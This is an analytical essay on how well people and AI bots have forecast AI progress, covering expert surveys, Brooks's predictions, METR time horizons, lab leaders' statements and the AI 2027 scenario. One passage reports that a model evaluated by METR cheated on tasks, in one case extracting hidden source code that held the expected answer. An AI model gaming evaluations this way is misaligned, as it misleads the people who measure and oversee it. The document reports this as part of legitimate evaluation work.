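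The best individual people may still have a slight lead over bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually in the summer, professionals took the top four places, compared with nine of the top ten in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, bots held five of the top ten places in August. In July, Astral Codex Ten judged in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that bots were very slightly better at finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

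The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He takes this back in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter. He had thought that forecasting depended on a feel for how things tend to go, which comes from life experience. He now thinks people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that an AI agent can do a week of his research in half an hour. One agent read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia.

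It is uncertain whether AI will become much better than people at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical events, because chance limits accuracy and the best people are already near that limit. Results so far are equally consistent with their prediction and with AI improving steadily and only now passing the human level. Forecasting contests over the next year or two should show which is right.

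Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters alike have underestimated its progress every year. Metaculus even encourages this habit in the bots it runs, instructing them that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

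## How accurate have AI researchers been about their own field?

AI researchers know their technology better than superforecasters do, and people were predicting when it would match humans before the field had a name. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reports that in 1950 Turing expected machines to pass his test 30% of the time by 2000, which no machine did. In 1958 Herbert Simon, an American economist who helped to found the field, wrote that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of human beings", since people could program any large, fast computer to show them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) links to a newsletter that quotes Simon as an early example of AI hype. Simon gave no date because he was describing the computers of 1958, and his claim was decades too early.

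AI's founders were better at judging which methods would work than when they would work. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) traces the simple artificial neurons in today's AI systems to work done between 1943 and 1960, including Marvin Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis on machines that learn. Neural networks did not overtake rival methods until about 2012.

### A database of 95 dates

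Kaj Sotala and Armstrong, who later organised the gradings of Kurzweil, wanted to know how well experts could predict when human-level AI would arrive. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey.

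Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 of them labelled "expert", and found that the dates often lay 50 years apart. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, which 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the other 33 gave. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They had expected this, because people develop good judgement through quick feedback, which nobody predicting human-level AI gets. The data also did not support the popular joke that researchers date AI to just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

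Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified. In that column, "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster relied on expert intuition instead of an argument, so Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding of the data.

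Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation. The table combines his figures, which Grace published, with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Forecasters | Dated AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Dated AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
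|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ a lot, but the numbers are rough because the data are sparse and the dates depend on how the statements are interpreted. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, changing the rule for converting statements into years moves the average predicted date from 2040 to 2067, though the median moves by only a few years.

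In late 2026, the AGI researchers' date of 2033 looks much more accurate than 2101, and probably more accurate than 2051. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* had argued, reasonably, that experts' public dates were probably decades too early, because optimists are more likely to enter the field, especially AGI research. Futurists gave almost the same date as the AGI researchers, so it is hard to attribute that date to technical knowledge.

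People have predicted for decades that AI is about twenty years away, and the most recent to do so may turn out to be right. The early predictions failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. But most of the predictions in the database date from after 2000, and someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2026 to 2035.

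### Asking thousands of researchers

Public predictions come from people who chose to make them, and surveying everyone who publishes in the field reduces this selection bias. Grace and others ran such a survey in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two more, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The surveys went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in a leading journal. Respondents in 2023 received $50, and 15% of the researchers reached took part.

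The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. HLMI meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a number of years, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fitted each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times that can have a long tail. They then averaged the curves year by year and published the year in which the average reached 50%.

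Suppose three people expect even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 10, 30 and 200 years respectively, and each person's probability that it still hasn't arrived halves over every such period. After 31 years, their probabilities that it has arrived are 88%, 51% and 10%. These average 50%, so the published answer would be 31 years, while the plain average of their dates would be 80. If the third person had answered "never", the published answer would rise only to 37 years. Because extreme answers have little effect, the survey can include people who say "never", whom the World Economic Forum left out of its averages in 2015.

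| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Only one of these dates has passed, the 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. HLMI did not arrive, which is consistent with a 10% chance. The other dates can't be scored yet, but they have been revised. The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, during which ChatGPT came out. The 2022 respondents probably did not foresee that progress, since their dates would otherwise have allowed for it.

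Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Respondents' forecasts did not differ significantly by years in the field or number of citations, but those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Individual answers ranged from the next few years to centuries away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

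### Why the wording moves the date by decades

The survey's question about occupations is nearly the same as its question about HLMI. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The forecast date for all occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI, but it was 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't explain the gap.

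Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This seems unlikely to matter much, since respondents would have to think such a disruption quite likely before it moved their even-odds date by decades.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the late dates. Respondents who were asked about occupations began by estimating when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common choices were in computing and mathematics. Only then did they estimate when all jobs would be automated. Having just pictured the hardest job to automate, they probably started from a late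 date.

A third estimate supports the earlier date. Researchers in the survey estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for all occupations. An area of research isn't the same as a task or a job, so the agreement could be partly coincidence.

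Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, and the second group within 34. Fixed years produced later dates in all three surveys.

One possible reason is that people don't work out what their probabilities imply. A cautious person asked how likely a milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 years might answer 5%, 10% and 20%. Those numbers sound modest, but a curve fitted to them doesn't reach 50% for more than 120 years. Few people who would give those answers would also say, if asked directly, that the even-odds date is in the middle of the next century. People may also take the listed years as a hint that the answer lies among them.

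Grace and colleagues accept that such large effects from question wording count against the accuracy of even the averaged answers. Depending on which question they cite, two people can honestly quote the same survey as showing that AI researchers expect human-level machines in 2047 or in 2116.

### The milestones

The surveys also covered specific tasks, and some of these forecasts can be checked. The 2023 survey listed 39 tasks and received about 250 answers on each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years.

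| Milestone | Even odds in the 2023 survey | Position in late 2026 | Timing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python code, such as a sorting program | About 2025 | Done by 2024 at the latest | Early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | By 2028 | Done | Early |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | By 2028 | Not clearly shown under these rules | Open |
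| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | By 2033 | Within a leading laboratory's reach | Early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | By 2033 | Robot hands are still slow | Open |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | By 2033 | Not clearly shown under these rules | Open |
| Do a truck driver's whole job | After 2033 | People still drive the trucks | Open |
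| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics unaided | After 2047 | Done with some human guidance | Early |

AI researchers were most clearly wrong about when AI would write simple code. The 2022 respondents expected this in about 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, and the 2023 respondents in about 2025, although AI could arguably do it already when they answered. The surveys kept every task from the 2016 list, whether or not the organizers thought AI had since achieved it. Many people who publish in AI therefore seem not to have known what existing systems could do.

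The essay had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. These detectors look for copied text, and a chatbot writes new sentences, so AI meets the criterion as worded. A teacher who also used software to detect machine writing might disagree.

The two games are harder to judge because the survey set unusual conditions that made them more difficult. The Go question limits how much a program can practice. Its text includes estimates that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life. The StarCraft question requires a program to beat the very best players at least half the time, using only what appears on the screen. In January 2019 a reader told Brooks that another DeepMind program, AlphaStar, had beaten a StarCraft professional, but that alone does not meet the milestone.

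The Putnam is a mathematics contest for university students, with very difficult problems that have known solutions. The verdict here is an inference. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the school mathematics olympiad in 2025 and was proving research-level theorems by 2026, so a leading laboratory's system could surely match the best students.

Mathematics produced the largest error. The 2023 survey's even-odds date for AI solving a problem from a list such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, was later than its date for HLMI. That makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task can do this one. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, as their example of an insight whose timing nobody can predict, and AI proved it in November 2026. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided part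 of the approach, so a strict grader would say that AI has not quite met the survey's condition of no further human input. Even so, the forecast looks at least two decades too late.

### Did thinking come early and physical work late?

The table seems to show that mental tasks came earlier than forecast, but it can't yet show that physical tasks are late. A milestone can't be late until its forecast date has passed, and of the eight dates, only the one for simple code clearly has. Until 2028 or so, nearly every milestone that can be judged will be one that came early.

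The order of the milestones is a fairer test. The 2023 respondents expected machines to fold laundry and assemble any Lego set before AI matched the best Putnam entrants. They also expected a robot to install the wiring in a new house before AI could routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals. Instead, the mathematics has come first. Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking of jobs had the same fault.

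Respondents had begun to correct this by 2023. Among those asked for the year by which a task had a given chance of being achieved, the expected wait for a best-selling novel by AI fell by about 6 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the wait for an automated AI researcher fell by about 22. The wait for laundry folding fell by less than a year, and the waits for Lego assembly and truck driving did not fall. An exception among the physical tasks was a two-legged robot that outruns the fastest people over five kilometres, for which the expected wait fell by 3.5 years.

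More recent information did not always help. For 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, respondents to the newer surveys predicted later dates. Where AI then did a task earlier than they predicted, the 2016 respondents may well have been closer to the actual date.

### Rodney Brooks marks his own work

Brooks has doubted many of the boldest claims about AI for years. He began studying it in 1976, built humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and co-founded the company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his latest scoring, covers events up to July 2026.

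Rodney Brooks mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He also predicts that things will happen "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars gives a year by which something will happen. This format favours a sceptic. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every entry would so far be right about everything that hasn't happened, just as someone who always forecasts "no tornado" is right on every day without one.

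Brooks's cautious predictions are valuable only because other people were predicting the opposite, and his caution proved a much better guide than their optimism. He collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. By his count, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 has come true.

The table compares his own marks with a plain reading of what he wrote.

| Prediction | His date | What happened | His mark | Plain reading |
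|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, Google's service, planned to reach 10 cities in 2026 | Right | Right |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of one city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers nearly this in San Francisco, with remote staff to help the cars | Undecided | Mostly wrong, about eight years too late |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right | Right |
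| Robots that carry parcels from van to front door, in use | Not before 2028 | No convincing demonstration | Right | Almost certainly right |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 | Right | Right year, wrong description |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Fluent chatbots, but limited memory | Too optimistic | Half right |
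| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both companies have paused their flights | Too optimistic | Wrong |

Brooks won't count Waymo as driverless because people help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He had already written in his 2019 scorecard that a service must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But by his own account, the remote staff give instructions and don't steer. Passengers ride in a car with no driver, which is what most readers in 2018 would have pictured, and he admits that the service looks and feels like the one he expected in 2032.

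He also judges his prediction about language models generously. He predicted that the next big thing would come from beyond deep learning, but the breakthrough came from deep learning itself, and he describes language models as deep networks with many more layers. He says he was lucky with the date and had no idea the breakthrough would be language models. None of his 2018 predictions about AI concerned programming or mathematics, where the largest advances came.

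In mid-2026 he settled seven predictions ahead of time, judging six right and one, about tourist flights, too optimistic. Nineteen remain open. He says he has not changed the predictions, but his 2019 scorecard gives 2022 as the earliest year for a first, restricted driverless taxi, while both 2026 scorecards give 2021. The discrepancy does not affect the score, because he does not accept any service so far as driverless.

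In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. That is fair for physical tasks, many of which have taken longer than even he expected. He had thought a laboratory might show a robot carrying a parcel to a front door by about 2025, and now doubts that anyone will demonstrate it this decade. He had also hoped for more progress on robots that help old people in and out of bed. He was not too optimistic about software. His chatbot forecast was roughly right, and he has so far been wrong that deep learning was close to its limits.

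Brooks attributes the slow progress to robots having to deal with forces and unfamiliar places. Humanoid robots perform somersaults on hard floors after practising them many times, but he thinks nothing they have shown compares with a child opening a strange door and walking through a cluttered house. He says widely used robot hands hardly improved in the four decades before 2018, and that progress since then has come mostly from suction grippers. Brooks runs a company that sells a different kind of robot, so he has an interest in doubting humanoids, but he also cites a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which people who make humanoids called them overhyped.

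In 2025 Brooks made five further predictions, covering the ten years to 2036, which are vaguer than his old ones. One is that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", and a grader will have to decide what counts as pathetic. The researchers' survey provides a more precise test. Its respondents gave at least even odds that by 2033 a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as the median worker in a clothing shop. If shops are using such robots by 2036, Brooks will have been wrong about robots, the subject he knows best.

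## Did forecasters foresee the AI progress of 2025 and 2026?

Most dates in the surveys of AI researchers are still years away, but since late 2024 several groups have been forecasting what AI will do within a year or so.

### A survey of people who expected a lot

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers, through its newsletter and on X, to forecast a set of AI measures for the end of that year. 421 people answered, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped to analyse the results. About three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the 2047 forecast in the 2023 survey of researchers, so this group seemed more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

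| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs to fix | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
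| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Of the five forecasts of test scores, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was somewhat too high. A forecast of no change would have been worse on all five. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The RE-Bench result is uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems and nobody had tested some of the strongest models of late 2025. The true best score may have been higher than the forecast. A few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest the test allows.

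The largest error was on revenue. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, and Epoch AI puts the real one at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected the companies' revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting point would have removed only part of the error. Respondents also expected more than three times as much public concern about AI as pollsters found, and a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

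Respondents did poorly at forecasting OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks. At the time, OpenAI rated risk in four areas, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. On weapons, many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new threat. But OpenAI's rule also covered a model that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

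Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped write the questions, remarks in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that accurate test forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The similar scores weaken that inference. Two people can agree on next year's test results and still be decades apart on HLMI, because one thinks the tests measure most of what matters and the other doesn't. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to views about the distant future.

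AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, with questions on tests, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The survey closed on January 25, and its questions resolve at the end of December.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a more careful exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys more than 330 experts, including leading computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Every month for three years, participants receive new questions, usually with definitions, background and a recent figure as a starting point. They give numerical forecasts and explain their reasons, and the institute repeats some questions to see how opinions change.

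Some events are hard to define, so the panel itself settles a few of the questions. Early on, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what the panel would later think about the speed of AI progress, but mistakenly presented their answers as the probability of the progress itself. It revised its report after a reader objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

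In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

A forecast about robotaxis will test whether experts also overestimate progress. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains his forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He assumed the share would only double every year, because companies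 must expand city by city and satisfy regulators in each. That gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Executives' forecasts about self-driving cars were too optimistic, so his 2027 figure looks safer than the median expert's.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes.

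Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

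The panel's answers look like an extension of an old trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the 50% horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days during 2025. If a horizon of 1.5 hours in late April doubled every 210 days, it would reach about 3.5 hours at the end of December, almost exactly what the panel said. Doubling every 135 days would bring it to about 5.6 hours.

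The panel's longer forecast, of when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, is harder to defend. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Even on the old, slow trend, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027. The superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts, the reverse of what happened with AI questions in 2022. Both groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, though a few forecasters may have reasonably doubted that METR could keep measuring such long tasks.

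When METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did so well that METR could not use them to set an upper limit on its ability. Later that month METR (2026) began to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

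In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still growing exponentially. In June, Mythos 5 had already generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview, and stronger models have come out since. The panel's medians for the end of 2026 are therefore almost certainly too low.

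Specialists who watch this measure closely made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, which produces the measure, predicted on January 14, 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she added some in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if the horizon could still be measured.

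Two statistical studies bear on how reliable the chart is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold gain in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth up to early 2025 came from progress through this easier range, but horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, concluded that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that an individual horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's true horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours.

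The sharpest criticism concerns how well the horizon reflects real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a forecast of the 80% horizon for September 2026, derived from another index of AI ability, with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. The forecast was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

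Naam's ratios overstate the gap, because nobody measured the 26.7 hours. He also lists readers' objections, including that Anthropic's models may be further ahead and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured is about fifteen times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Test tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, both of which office work often lacks. Someone who forecast the METR figure correctly would still have had a poor idea of how much of an employee's work an AI could take over.

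### The Riemann hypothesis and the small print

In its second round of questions, in 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median estimate was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

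The panel's question is still open, however, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, the institute can recognise it in 2029 at the earliest. The only Millennium problem it has recognised as solved so far, the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years from publication, and a similar delay would put recognition in about 2034. Five specialist mathematicians would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably essential, a condition that should be easy to meet here.

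Mayland had read these rules before he answered. He put the chance at 2% for 2027, because the two-year wait made it nearly impossible, and at 40% for 2030. The table shows how his Brier score and the panel's on the 2030 question depend on when the institute acts.

| Forecaster | Probability by 2030 | Score if the institute recognises the proof in time | Score if it is too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
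| Median expert | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Median superforecaster | 20.5% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The mathematics is finished, but a committee's timetable will therefore decide who gets the better score. For people who wanted to know when AI would be able to do this, Mayland's 40% was the better forecast, though still too low. His 2% for 2027 will almost certainly earn a near-perfect score, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as the chance that AI would solve such a problem by then.

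Mayland suggests that the small print may explain the panel's low number, and it probably explains some of it. But it can't explain the panel's 2040 forecast, for which a wait of two or even seven years matters much less. The median expert still gave only 60%, and a quarter gave 30% or less. Many of them doubted that AI could do the mathematics.

The same event can count under one question's wording but not under another's. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A copy of the page from before the Riemann proof shows a median date of December 2035 among 17 forecasters. Because Alpöge guided part of the work, the proof may never count for the Metaculus question, even if it settles the LEAP question.

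### What the heads of the laboratories said

Mayland's estimate was higher than the panel's mainly because Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Leaders of other AI companies have also made predictions with dates.

| Who and when | Statement | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
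|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | It did not | Missed |
| Hassabis, early 2025 | Google DeepMind perhaps 18 months from solving a Millennium problem | Mid-2026 | Anthropic's AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November | Close on the date, wrong company |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Up to a year late, even at his own company |
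| Amodei, March 2025 | AI perhaps writing essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | People still write some of it | Missed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | True of some kinds of work | Open |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Not yet | Open |

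Hassabis did best. Mullins's 30% rule would allow an error of about five months on an 18-month forecast, and the November proof falls just within that margin. A strict grader would object that he was talking about his own company, and that press reports linked his remark to a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equations. Even so, he expected something within two years that the expert panel gave a 20% chance of happening within five years.

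Amodei's 2025 remark was about code in general, but the evidence for 90% covers only Anthropic's own code. It comes from a securities filing by Anthropic, which Infobae describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic builds the tool and has every reason to use it, so the share across the whole software industry must be lower. Still, he was right about the direction, and most programmers at the time would have dismissed the number.

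His broader claim, about "almost all things", has 13 months left to come true. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In METR's November tests, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. AI would have to improve a great deal at this kind of work during 2027 for Amodei to be right.

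These leaders have an interest in sounding confident, since they raise money on what they promise. They also see new models before anyone else. Early access seems to have mattered more than that incentive in mathematics and programming, where their predicted dates were months too early and those of outside experts were years too late. It helped them much less with general claims such as Musk's. Luu noticed the same advantage among Microsoft's executives in the 1990s. No one has scored a full list of the leaders' statements, so their hit rate is unknown.

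### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Some of the story's numerical predictions could be checked within months.

The scenario's numbers for 2025 were too high. In August of that year, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the month, when the real figure was 75%. The best score was still 80.9% in December. Another commenter noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's best figure for a model released that year was 55 minutes, and the horizon passed three hours the following spring.

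The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario early in 2026. It estimated that the numerical measures had moved at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. At that pace, twelve months of change in the scenario would take about eighteen months. The 65% figure deserves some trust because it is unflattering to the people who calculated it. The verdict on the descriptive predictions deserves less, because those predictions are looser and the graders had written them.

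The group's members did well as individual forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. RE-Bench hurt Kokotajlo's and Larsen's rankings most, because they expected faster progress than occurred. They also overestimated the speed of progress in the scenario, by a larger margin.

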